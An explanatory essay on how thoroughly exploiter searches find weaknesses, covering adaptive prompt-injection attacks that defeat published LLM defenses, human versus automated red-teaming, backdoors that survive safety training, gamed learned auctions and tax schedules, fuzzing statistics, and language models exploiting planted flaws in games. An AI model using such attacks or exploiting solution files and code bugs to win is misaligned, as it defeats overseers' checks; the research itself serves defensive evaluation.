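Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search. A gradient search uses the target's internal calculations to choose small changes to the attack's text. A reinforcement-learning search trains a language model to write attacks, with higher rewards for those that come closer to working. An evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising attacks and has a language model write variations on them. The fourth was a contest in which more than 500 people competed to write attacks for $20,000 in prizes. The table gives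 the results of the automated searches.

| Defense | How it works | Search | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Evolutionary | 95% or more |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Evolutionary | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds an optimized instruction | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
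| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Evolutionary | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Evolutionary | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Evolutionary | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Runs a hidden test on the input | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time | Evolutionary | 95% |

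The researchers chose whichever search they thought most likely to break each defense, so most defenses faced only one automated method. The table therefore can't show which search is best. RPO faced two methods, which work very differently but succeeded almost equally often.

The contest allows a more direct comparison because Nasr and colleagues had results from a static attack, the evolutionary search and people on the same 29 scenarios. The static attack never worked, the search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in each.

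### Method, compute or adaptation?

Replacing a static attack with an evolutionary search changes the method, allows many more tries and lets the attacker adapt to the defense. Tests on undefended models help separate these effects, because these models have no defense to adapt to. The table gives success rates for both attacks on a set of prompt-injection tasks.

| Target model | Static, no defense | Search, no defense | Static, Spotlighting | Search, Spotlighting |
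|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 1% | 99% |

The search did far better than the static attack even without a defense, so most of the improvement didn't come from adapting to Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues also noticed no difference in which types of attack worked with and without the prompt-based defenses.

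A static test of a defense can be misleading. The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a designer who measured 0% after adding Spotlighting would have learned nothing about Spotlighting. Under the evolutionary search, the success rate was 47% with Spotlighting and 75% without it, so Spotlighting may have helped. But the search ran only once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs.

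The effect of compute is harder to isolate, because the static attack used a single template while the search could query the target up to 800 times. The median successful search needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defense, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. Nasr and colleagues expect running several searches in parallel to help more than making one search longer, but in the learned auction, longer searches helped much more than extra starts.

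The results against MELON show most clearly how much adapting to a defense helps. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes any of the same actions in both runs. On Llama-3.3, the evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time when it was given no information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when it was given full information.

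The reinforcement-learning results can't separate the effect of the search method from the effect of adaptation in this way, because those exploiters received a description of how each defense worked. Against Data Sentinel, the exploiter scored poorly at first, then found a few attacks that partly worked and improved rapidly. If the researchers had stopped early, they might have concluded that the defense was strong, much as Wang and colleagues nearly did with the cyclic exploiter in Go.

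The target also affects how much the search method matters. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that adaptive attacks did far better than static ones. Attacks that try to persuade the model in a single message succeeded only 0.42% of the time against Fable 5. Against a minor update to the model, they succeeded 7.63% of the time, within a percentage point of the success rate of a full tree search. The study also found that much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to adaptive search came from declining to engage. A model that refuses more requests will do better on such tests without necessarily being harder to break when it does engage.

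### Do people find what programs miss?

The contestants' perfect record on the 29 scenarios came from many people's attempts, while the evolutionary search had one run per scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search. The search beat the other two people.

The number of contestants alone could explain much of the difference. If each contestant had a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, and their attempts were independent, then at least one of 100 contestants would break it more than 99% of the time. They wouldn't need to be better than the program or to use different ideas.

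OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a prompt-injection challenge, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, but its attack training had used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. The two comparisons used different targets, tasks and people, so they don't contradict each other, but together they show that we can't assume either people or programs will find more.

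These success rates also don't show whether people and programs find different exploit classes. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the evolutionary search's attacks, although they used many languages, formats and disguises. That search did much better than static attacks, apparently by using familiar ideas more effectively.

OpenAI's trained exploiters seem to have found new kinds of attack. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that an exploiter for OpenAI's browser agent found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. GPT-Red also found a new class of attack, which imitates the target's own reasoning. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained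 on GPT-Red's attacks.

The browser agent's exploiter may have made these discoveries because of how it searched. It could test an attack in a simulator and read the target's full reasoning before trying again, which outside attackers can't do. But its capability may also have mattered, since it was itself an advanced language model, and OpenAI expects it to improve as the underlying models do. Giving a weaker model the same simulator and training would help show how much of the success came from the search setup and how much from the model's capability.

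### When hardening carries over

If different searches find different weaknesses, training a target against one search may not protect it from another. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this mostly on classifiers, which here are language models that sort text into categories such as spam and not spam. Their largest models had more than a thousand times as many parameters as their smallest.

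The researchers' main attack was a gradient search that added ten tokens to the end of a text to make the classifier mislabel it. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

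The protection carried over to a longer version of the same attack. For models of every size, it also carried over to BEAST, a different method that builds up its added text one token at a time. But Howe and colleagues ran BEAST with reduced settings that made it weaker than the gradient attack, so the result doesn't show that the protection can carry over to a different search of equal strength.

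Howe and colleagues then used the same gradient attack but moved the added tokens. When the tokens were 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens were at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. This last test took a lot of compute, so the researchers ran it on only one training run per model, but it suggests that even the large models had learned to resist the attack only near its usual position.

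Training against a weak attack helped much less. Howe and colleagues also trained classifiers against random tokens, then tested them with the gradient attack. The training lowered the attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models benefited less.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed these experiments with a fixed target of at most 10% attack success. After training against random tokens, no saved version of any model met that target under the gradient attack on any of the four tasks. The lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. After training against the gradient attack, all 16 spam classifiers that Canale analyzed met the target.

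Hardening a target can make it weaker against another kind of search. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared the language model Qwen3-4B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to be safer. The table shows how often each attack succeeded within ten queries.

| Attack | Original model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the prompt | 98% | 75% |
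| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |
| Gradient search | 36% | 67% |

A designer who used only the rewriting attack would conclude that the training had worked, while the gradient search alone would suggest that it had backfired. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the safety training used attacks in natural language, while gradient searches often produce strings that no person would write. This could explain why the training didn't help against the gradient search, but not why it made the model more vulnerable.

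The choice of search doesn't always change the conclusion. Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked four versions of the model Tulu 3 from different stages of its training. All three attacks did worst against the version trained to imitate good answers, and all did better again after later training. When different searches produce the same pattern, it is more likely to reflect the target.

A separate pilot by Canale gives a simpler example of a weakness that training can miss. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger, in five sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. Safety training on examples that included the trigger removed the behavior within 128 to 256 examples. Safety training on examples without the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. A designer who doesn't know the trigger may therefore see a model behave perfectly during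 safety training while the backdoor remains.

Overall, hardening carries over best to attacks that are weaker than those used in training or very similar to them, and poorly to stronger attacks, distant positions and unfamiliar kinds of text. The target that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained with AdvGRPO may be another example, since it resisted standard harmful requests better than unfamiliar attacks.

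Some defenses avoid the problem by limiting what an attack can change. One kind makes the model choose its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so instructions hidden in that text can't alter the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these defenses out because their attacks, whichever search produced them, would be guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. But choosing actions first only works for tasks that the model can plan in advance.

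### Could scale eventually favor the defender?

Howe and colleagues also asked who benefits when both sides have more compute. For classifiers of each size, they measured how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted both quantities on logarithmic scales and looked at the slope:

slope = change in log(attack compute) / change in log(defense compute)

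With a slope of 1, doubling the defender's compute would force the attacker to double theirs. Every measured slope was below 1. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, a defender who uses four times as much compute only doubles the compute the attacker needs. For a model of fixed size, the attacker therefore gains the advantage as both sides use more compute.

At every level of defense compute, attacking a larger model takes more compute. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. Without adversarial training, however, larger classifiers were more robust on only some tasks.

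Canale's reanalysis provides some support for this argument. For spam classifiers with N parameters, the compute needed to reach the 10% target was roughly:

defense compute = a · N^0.60

Here a is a constant. A model ten times as large needs about four times as much compute to defend, since 10^0.60 ≈ 4. Its original training needs ten times as much compute, so defense is a smaller share of the total. That share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

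The exponent is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. It may also be too low, because the smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only five. Canale suspects this difference made the small models look harder to defend than they were. Among the four smallest sizes, which all used the same number of rounds, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

Attackers can change their method, which is a bigger problem for the argument. Canale's calculation uses the same gradient attack in training and testing. When Howe and colleagues used a new attack or moved the added tokens, the slopes became even less favorable to the defender.

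Ehghaghi and colleagues show how much the choice of attack can matter. They plot risk-compute curves, which show the share of harmful requests an attack has got the model to fulfil after a given amount of computation. The table gives one point on these curves for two sizes of Qwen2.5, the average computation (in trillions of arithmetic operations) at which half the requests have succeeded.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
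|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Another model rewrites the prompt | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

Most of the larger model's apparent gain in safety against the gradient search probably comes from the compute needed to run the search. Each step runs the target more than 100 times, so it takes roughly 14 times as much compute on a model 14 times the size. The larger model was also somewhat harder to break, since the search's success rate after ten queries fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one. With templates, the success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

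An attacker who can choose among methods will use the cheapest one:

cost to the attacker = min over methods m of cost(m)

The minimum is 8.2 trillion operations for the smaller model and 22.8 trillion for the larger one. Increasing the model's size therefore multiplied the computation needed to attack it by 2.8, not 20. Even 22.8 trillion is only an upper limit on what a well-informed attacker would need, because an untried method may take less computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test attacks that adapt to the defense, which they expect would make the models look less robust.

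## What has been found for auctions and tax rules?

In an auction, an exploiter is a bidder who gains by misstating what the items are worth. Designers have trained neural networks to run auctions while searching for profitable false bids, and other researchers later repeated some of those searches with stronger methods. Auctions therefore give unusually direct evidence of how much a search can miss, while the evidence on tax rules is more limited.

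### Strategyproofness and regret

An auction is strategyproof if no bidder can do better than bidding truthfully, whatever the others bid. The standard example is the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 0.8 to a bidder whose only rival bids 0.5. A truthful bid wins at a price of 0.5, for a gain of 0.3. Any other bid above 0.5 gives the same result, and any bid below 0.5 loses. If the rival had bid 0.9, the bidder could have won only by paying 0.9 for something worth 0.8.

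Regret measures how far an auction falls short of this standard:

regret of bidder i = average over v of [max over b of uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(vᵢ)]

Here v is a set of valuations, one for each bidder, drawn from the population the auctioneer expects. Bidder i gains uᵢ(b) from bidding b and uᵢ(vᵢ) from bidding truthfully, assuming everyone else bids truthfully. A search that misses the best false bid will underestimate regret, as with exploitability in poker.

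In 1981, the economist Roger Myerson worked out which strategyproof auction earns the most revenue from selling a single item. Designers turned to machine learning because nobody has a general solution for several bidders and several items. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) note in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* that exact formulas exist only for very restricted cases.

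### Training an auction against false bids

Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, introduced RegretNet, a neural network that takes in all the bids and outputs each bidder's chance of getting each item and the price each bidder pays. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of valuations.
2. Give each bidder a false bid and improve it in 25 small steps, each in the direction that most increases that bidder's gain while the other bids stay fixed.
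3. Use the resulting gains to estimate regret.
4. Adjust the network to raise revenue and lower the estimated regret.
5. From time to time, increase the penalty on regret.

Dütting and colleagues used a much stronger search for the final test, with 1,000 random starting bids and 2,000 steps from each. In one setting, two bidders competed for two items, and each bidder valued each item at a random amount between 0 and 1. RegretNet earned 0.878 on average with regret below 0.001. The better of two earlier strategyproof designs earned 0.862.

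RegretNet's training runs a separate search for every set of valuations, even when two sets are almost identical. Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction learning as a two-player game*, replaced these searches with a second network, the misreporter, which takes in valuations and outputs a false bid for each bidder. In their system, ALGnet, the misreporter updates several times for each update of the auction. They reset the misreporter regularly early in training, which sped up learning. ALGnet's revenue and regret were about the same as RegretNet's. A shared network can apply what it learns from one valuation to similar ones, but this sharing might also make it miss a loophole that only bidders with a few particular valuations can exploit.

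Rahme and colleagues also explain why a little regret matters. With a single bidder, one can convert any auction with revenue P and regret R into a strategyproof one with revenue:

(√P − √R)²

If revenue P is 1 and regret R is 0.01, the converted auction earns 0.81, so removing a regret of 1% of revenue can mean giving up 19% of revenue. If the search missed most of the regret and R is really 0.04, the converted auction earns 0.64. Whether the formula also holds for several bidders was an open problem when the paper was written.

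### A false bid that a local search misses

Suppose a learned auction follows the second-price rule almost perfectly, but sells the item for 0.10 to a bidder who bids between 0.10 and 0.15. As before, the item is worth 0.8 to the bidder, and the rival bids 0.5.

| Bid | Result | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Wins, pays 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Between 0.15 and 0.5 | Loses | 0 |
| Between 0.10 and 0.15 | Wins, pays 0.1 | 0.7 |
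| Below 0.10 | Loses | 0 |

The best false bid gains 0.7, which is 0.4 more than the 0.3 gained by bidding truthfully. A search that starts at the truthful bid of 0.8 and tries small changes finds the same gain of 0.3 at every nearby bid, and a drop to zero if the bid goes below 0.5, so it reports no regret.

Random starting bids help because each has a 5% chance of landing in the loophole. A search with ten starts finds it about 40% of the time, and one with 100 starts finds it more than 99% of the time. But if the loophole requires bids in that range on three items at once, the chance per start falls to 0.0125%, and a search with 1,000 starts finds it about 12% of the time. A real network's outputs usually change more smoothly, so following the slope may move a search toward the loophole or away from it.

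For one item, a computer can simply try 1,000 evenly spaced bids. For ten items, the same precision requires 10^30 combinations.

### What stronger searches found

You and colleagues had shown that longer searches found far more regret in ALGnet. They also tested each of three learned auctions with the search settings that designers had used for the other two. The third auction was RegretFormer, from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022). The table shows the regret, in thousandths, that each search found with three bidders and ten items.

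| Auction | RegretNet's search | ALGnet's search | RegretFormer's search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1.62 | 0.40 | 1.55 | 1.62 |
| ALGnet | 4.78 | 1.56 | 3.89 | 4.73 |
| RegretFormer | 10.59 | 144.02 | 5.17 | 365.80 |

None of the original searches was best for every auction. RegretNet's search takes 2,000 fairly large steps from each of 1,000 starts, while ALGnet's takes 300 very small steps from each of 300 starts. In RegretFormer, ALGnet's search found almost 14 times as much regret as RegretNet's, with less than a twentieth as many steps in total. In RegretNet, it found only a quarter as much as RegretNet's own search.

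The last column shows a new method, which tries 1,000 possible bids for each item while keeping the bidder's other bids truthful. It then starts the usual search from the best of these bids, both separately and combined. For RegretFormer, You and colleagues also added 240 random or randomly altered starts. The new method found about 70 times as much regret in RegretFormer as the auction's own search did. RegretFormer had looked like the best of the three because it earned 6.18, compared with about 5.55 for the others, but the 6.18 assumes truthful bids.

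RegretNet's regret did not rise in this setting, which suggests that its original search was good, though a different method might find more regret. With five bidders, the new method raised the regret estimate from 0.00472 to 0.00525.

The exploiters in these retests were stronger than the ones the designers had used only in the sense that they were better at searching for false bids. None of these searches has any general capability, so the large differences between them are evidence that an exploiter search reveals only what that search can find. The retests don't show how a more capable bidder would do, such as a language model that could study the auction and design its own search.

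The retests also show that a search that works on small problems can fail on larger ones. With two bidders and two items, You and colleagues checked every combination of bids on a fine grid and found that ALGnet's regret was 0.72 thousandths. ALGnet's own search had found 0.71. With three bidders and ten items, the same settings found only a third of the regret that the new method did, so a designer who had checked the search only on the small auction could have reasonably but wrongly trusted it on the larger one.

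### Certified regret

Another approach is to prove that no better false bid exists. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues did this for modified versions of RegretNet in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020). They replaced parts of the network that a solver can't represent exactly so they could write the whole auction as an integer program, a set of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a given set of valuations, a solver then finds the bidder's best possible false bid and proves that none is better.

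The table compares the average certified regret with what an ordinary search found. The two-bidder rows are for the first bidder.

| Auction | Search | Certified | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bidder, two items | 0.003 | 0.004 | 70% |
| One bidder, two items, simplified payments | 0.009 | 0.011 | 84% |
| Two bidders, two items | 0.008 | 0.013 | 63% |
| Two bidders, two items, simplified payments | 0.006 | 0.011 | 53% |

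The shares are approximate because Curry and colleagues ran the search on 3,000 random sets of valuations and the certifier on 1,000 others. The search started from the truthful bids and took 1,000 steps, without the many random starts that Dütting and colleagues had used. As in the worked example, the best false bids were often far from the truthful ones, which may explain some of what the search missed.

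A certificate covers only the valuations that the solver checked. With two bidders and two items, a few of these valuations had a regret of around 0.1, many times the average, so unchecked valuations could have even higher regret. The method is also slow. Each certificate took an average of 72 seconds for the largest auction, which had three bidders and three items, and 161 seconds for two bidders and three items. Extra items generally slow the solver more than extra bidders do, because it considers only one bidder's false bids at a time.

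More recent work suggests that some learned auctions pass such checks. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) used RegretNet for comparison in auctions where one bidder's value gives information about another's. It reports that every RegretNet auction in its results was verified as fully strategyproof. For a group of ten auctions, checks with integer programs took 21 to 100 minutes.

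### Removing the reason to lie

Designers can avoid searching for false bids by building an auction that is strategyproof whatever the network learns. One way is to offer each bidder a menu of items and prices. *BundleFlow* (2025) gives two conditions for making such an auction strategyproof, which the economist Peter Hammond established in 1979. The bidder's own bid must not affect the menu, and the auction must give the bidder whichever option is best according to that bid. A false bid can then change the outcome only by making the auction choose an option that is no better for the bidder from the same menu.

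With several bidders, two might choose the same item. *GemNet* (2024) adjusts the learned menus until bidders' choices never conflict, while keeping the auction exactly strategyproof. It covers bidders who value items separately or want only one. *BundleFlow* handles bidders who value combinations of items, but only in auctions with a single bidder, and leaves auctions with several to future work. *MenuNet* (2026) applies the same idea to matching markets, which assign people to places such as schools or jobs.

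Strategyproofness guarantees only that a single bidder can't gain by misstating its valuations. It doesn't cover bidders who coordinate their bids or enter under several names. A strategyproof auction may be safe only against the actions in its designer's model, like the poker bot that was nearly unexploitable until opponents used other bet sizes.

GemNet also provides a check on RegretNet, whose auctions are not exactly strategyproof. With two bidders and two items, GemNet earns 0.876, almost as much as the 0.878 that Dütting and colleagues reported for RegretNet. Most of RegretNet's gain over earlier designs therefore did not come from undetected regret.

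Jiang and colleagues calculate a ceiling on the revenue of any strategyproof auction. They assign a weight to each possible false report and prove that any set of weights meeting certain conditions gives a valid ceiling. They then use a neural network to search for weights that make the ceiling as low as possible. If this search is poor, the ceiling is still valid but higher than necessary, whereas a poor search for false bids makes an auction look safer than it is.

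| Setting | GemNet | Ceiling | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bidders, two items | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.908 |
| Three bidders, two items | 1.079 | 1.120 | 1.111 |

In the first row, Jiang and colleagues' own version of RegretNet earned more than any strategyproof auction could, so some bidder must be able to gain by lying. Its measured regret was 0.001. The original version earned 0.878, which is below the ceiling for strategyproof auctions.

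Revenue below the ceiling doesn't show that an auction is safe. In the same two-bidder setting, You and colleagues tested a version of RegretFormer with a stricter limit on regret. It earned 0.862, less than GemNet. Its own search had found a regret of 0.00004, but the stronger search found 0.018.

### What simulated taxpayers learned

A tax schedule is also a mechanism, and taxpayers can exploit it without lying. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates small economies in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the agents. The agents learn to maximize their own well-being, which depends on their after-tax income and how much they work, while the planner learns to maximize a measure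 of social welfare. The agents first practice under random tax rates to keep this joint training stable.

High-income agents learned to move work, and therefore income, between tax years so that more of their income was taxed at low rates. To take a made-up example, suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins each year and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 60. If the two rates are swapped, it pays 20 with steady earnings and 60 with bunched earnings.

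This fits the simulation results. The planner's schedule taxed income between 39 and 160 coins at the highest rates and income from 160 to 510 coins at low rates. Zheng and colleagues did not see the same behavior under a simplified version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income.

Despite this gaming, the planner's taxes raised one measure of welfare by 8% and another by 12% in a four-agent economy, compared with taxes based on a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

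But these gains depend on what the agents could do. They could change when and how much they worked, but not hide income or set up a company. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that the ranking of the tax schedules holds only if there are no responses beyond the actions in the model.

The study's main results don't include a test of the finished tax schedule against agents stronger than those used in training. Such a test would be valuable because Pan and colleagues found that larger agents sometimes start gaming a reward abruptly. The closest experiment is in an earlier version of the study, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), which applied a learned tax policy to paid human participants without readjusting it. The policy balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez taxes and did better on a welfare measure that gives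 more weight to people with low incomes. The participants differed from the trained agents but weren't necessarily better at avoiding tax.

*LLM Economist* (2025) simulates more capable taxpayers by using language models as workers, each with an invented biography. However, these workers respond to taxes only by changing how much they work, so they have even less room for avoidance than taxpayers who can move income between years.

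Real tax avoidance allows many more actions. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) cites a 2016 study showing that illicit avoidance schemes can have an evolutionary structure. This fits co-evolutionary models of tax evasion, in which schemes and the rules for detecting them adapt to each other, much as in co-training. If new schemes usually develop from old ones, a search that starts from known schemes may keep producing variants of them, as the Go exploiters did with rings.

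*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* proposes translating legal text into a formal language so that a planning program can reason about which actions the rules allow. This could reveal a scheme that nobody has tried, if the translation keeps the detail that makes the scheme possible.

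## How can one tell what a search has missed?

A weakness that every search misses doesn't appear in the results, but the pattern of what a search did find gives some indication of how much is left. Software testers face the same problem with fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of semi-random inputs to other software and watch for crashes. They have borrowed the statistics that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

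### Counting the classes found only once

Suppose that 40 independent runs of a search each find one exploit. Thirty-eight of the exploits belong to the same class, and two other classes turn up once each. Any of the 40 runs could have come last. In two of those 40 cases, the last run would have found a class that the other 39 had missed, so the next run has about a 2/40, or 5%, chance of finding something new. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

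chance that the next run finds a new class ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of classes found exactly once, and n is the number of runs. A 5% chance per run matters if attackers can repeat the search often, because fifty more runs would find something new about 92% of the time.

A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the total number of classes the search could find. It adds f₁² / (2f₂) to the number already found, where f₂ is the number of classes found exactly twice. If f₂ is zero, as in this example, it adds f₁(f₁ − 1) / 2 instead, which gives 3 + 1 = 4 classes. These figures are rough when the counts are so small. If all 40 runs had found the same class, the Good-Turing estimate would be zero, but there would still be about a 13% chance of 40 runs missing another class that each run had a 5% chance of finding.

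*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied both formulas to fuzzing by treating each path through a program as a species. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had turned up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate was therefore about 7 in a million, which meant an expected wait of about a minute and a half for a new path. After 24 hours, only 95 paths had turned up exactly once, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes.

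By Chao's formula, the fuzzer had found about 78% of the paths it could reach after 12 hours and 98% after 24. Someone judging only by the time since the last discovery would have thought the search was closer to finished at 12 hours, when the fuzzer had found nothing new for 18 minutes, than at 24 hours, when it had found a new path 31 seconds earlier. Researchers who train exploiters often stop when the success rate levels off, which may be just as unreliable a sign.

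### What the estimate assumes

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that runs are independent and that the chance of finding a given class is the same in every run. A fuzzer that builds on its earlier finds breaks this assumption. Ten minutes into Böhme's example, the tests had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and the formula predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes. Actual coverage was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had found inputs that led to a new part of the program. The cyclic exploiter's win rate against KataGo similarly jumped after a long plateau. Böhme's estimates were otherwise fairly accurate in tests on six programs, so some dependence between runs is tolerable.

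For trained exploiters, the safest unit to count is a whole training run from a fresh start. An exploiter that settles on one strategy and then writes a thousand attacks has made only one independent search. The nine successive Go exploiters also count as one search.

The estimate also depends on how the designer sorts exploits into classes. Suppose nine independent Go searches had each found a different kind of ring. If all rings belong to one class, no class has turned up exactly once, and the estimate is 0%. If each kind of ring is its own class, every class has turned up exactly once, and the estimate is 100%. A designer should choose the sorting rule before seeing the results, and report estimates under both a broad and a narrow rule if the two estimates differ much.

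Patching the target after every find makes the counts useless, because no class can turn up twice. But leaving it unpatched wastes computing time on repeat finds. The software-engineering blog Shape of Code (2023) describes an experiment in which eight fuzzers tested a program called JasPer, most of them more than 1,500 times, without anyone fixing the faults. They found 77 distinct coding mistakes but also hit the same ones repeatedly, and a crash usually ends the run. A reasonable compromise is to leave the target alone for one batch of runs, make the estimate, and then patch everything the batch found.

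Even with perfect counts, the estimate covers only what the search can generate and the judge can recognize. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives the example of an Android app that fails only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find the fault, so its estimate won't include it. Böhme concludes that the estimate describes the risk from an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. That excludes the stronger agents that most worry designers of AI systems.

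### The price of the next discovery

The same statistics explain why searches slow down. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analyzed more than four years of processor time spent testing almost 300 programs. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs again. With 512 machines, bugs that had taken 5 hours and 40 minutes to find would take less than a minute. But finding more bugs in the same time takes far more machines, perhaps twice as many for each additional bug.

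This happens when a few bugs are easy to find and many are very hard. Suppose one machine has a 1/2 chance of finding the easiest bug within an hour, a 1/4 chance of finding the next, then 1/8, and so on. Doubling the number of machines then lets the search find about one more bug in an hour. The rule wouldn't hold if all the bugs were equally hard to find or if only one were left.

Böhme and Falk estimated the results for larger fleets by rescaling the times from single-machine runs, without running the fleets themselves. They assumed that machines could share their finds instantly, so real fleets would need more machine time. The pattern also had exceptions. In a three-month test of one program, progress suddenly sped up before settling into a new steady rate.

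If exploit classes follow the same pattern, a defender who has searched thoroughly gains some protection against attackers who use the same method. Suppose the defender used 100 times as much computing power as before, found five more weaknesses and fixed them. An attacker with the same method might need another hundredfold increase to find the next five. But several practitioners told Böhme and Falk that improving the fuzzer helps more than adding machines, and one said that a better fuzzer can cut the cost of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. An attacker with a new method might therefore need little computing power to find weaknesses that the defender did not have enough computing power to find.

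Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* weighs the cost of further testing against the cost of the vulnerabilities it would prevent. For an exploiter search, suppose a run costs $1,000 and each missed class would cost $50,000 on average. The next run is worth about $2,500 if it has a 5% chance of finding a new class, so it makes sense to continue, but if the chance is 1% the run is worth only $500 and the money would be better spent on a different search.

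### Comparing two methods

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches. Ecologists developed it to count animals by marking those they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose that one method finds 8 exploit classes, another finds 6, and 4 appear on both lists. The second method found half of the first method's classes. If it finds half of all classes, its 6 imply that there are 12:

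estimated total = (8 × 6) / 4 = 12

The two methods have found 10 different classes between them, out of an estimated total of about 12, which leaves about 2 undiscovered. The estimate is sensitive to small changes, since an overlap of 3 classes would have given a total of 16.

The calculation assumes that a class found by one method is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. This assumption usually fails because both methods tend to find the easy classes. Suppose there are 20 classes, 10 easy and 10 hard, and each method finds an easy class 80% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. On average, each method finds 9 classes, with 6.5 in common, so the estimate is about 12, which is 8 too low. Classes that neither method can reach don't affect the estimate. The estimate can also be too high if the two methods specialize in different weaknesses, because they will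 then have little overlap.

Choosing methods with little in common, such as people and a gradient search, therefore helps, though the same judge may score both and miss the same kinds of success in each. Böhme calls for ways to measure how far the search spaces of two fuzzers overlap. Published comparisons of exploiters rarely allow this calculation, because they usually report how often each method succeeded and not which classes it found.

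### Planting flaws on purpose

A designer can also plant known flaws in a target and see how many the search finds. If it finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, it presumably finds about three-quarters of the natural ones too. Finding six natural flaws would then suggest that there are about eight in total.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted flaws in text-based games and gave language models access to a simulated file system. Some games had a file containing the solution, and others had a bug in their code, which the models could read. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, when a guess was too short, the program filled it out with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's private instructions or insert text of its own. Software recorded each use of a planted flaw, so the results didn't depend on another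 model's judgment.

The table shows how often four of the twelve models used each kind of flaw at least once in three consecutive games.

| Model | Solution file | Code bug | Read instructions | Insert text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% |
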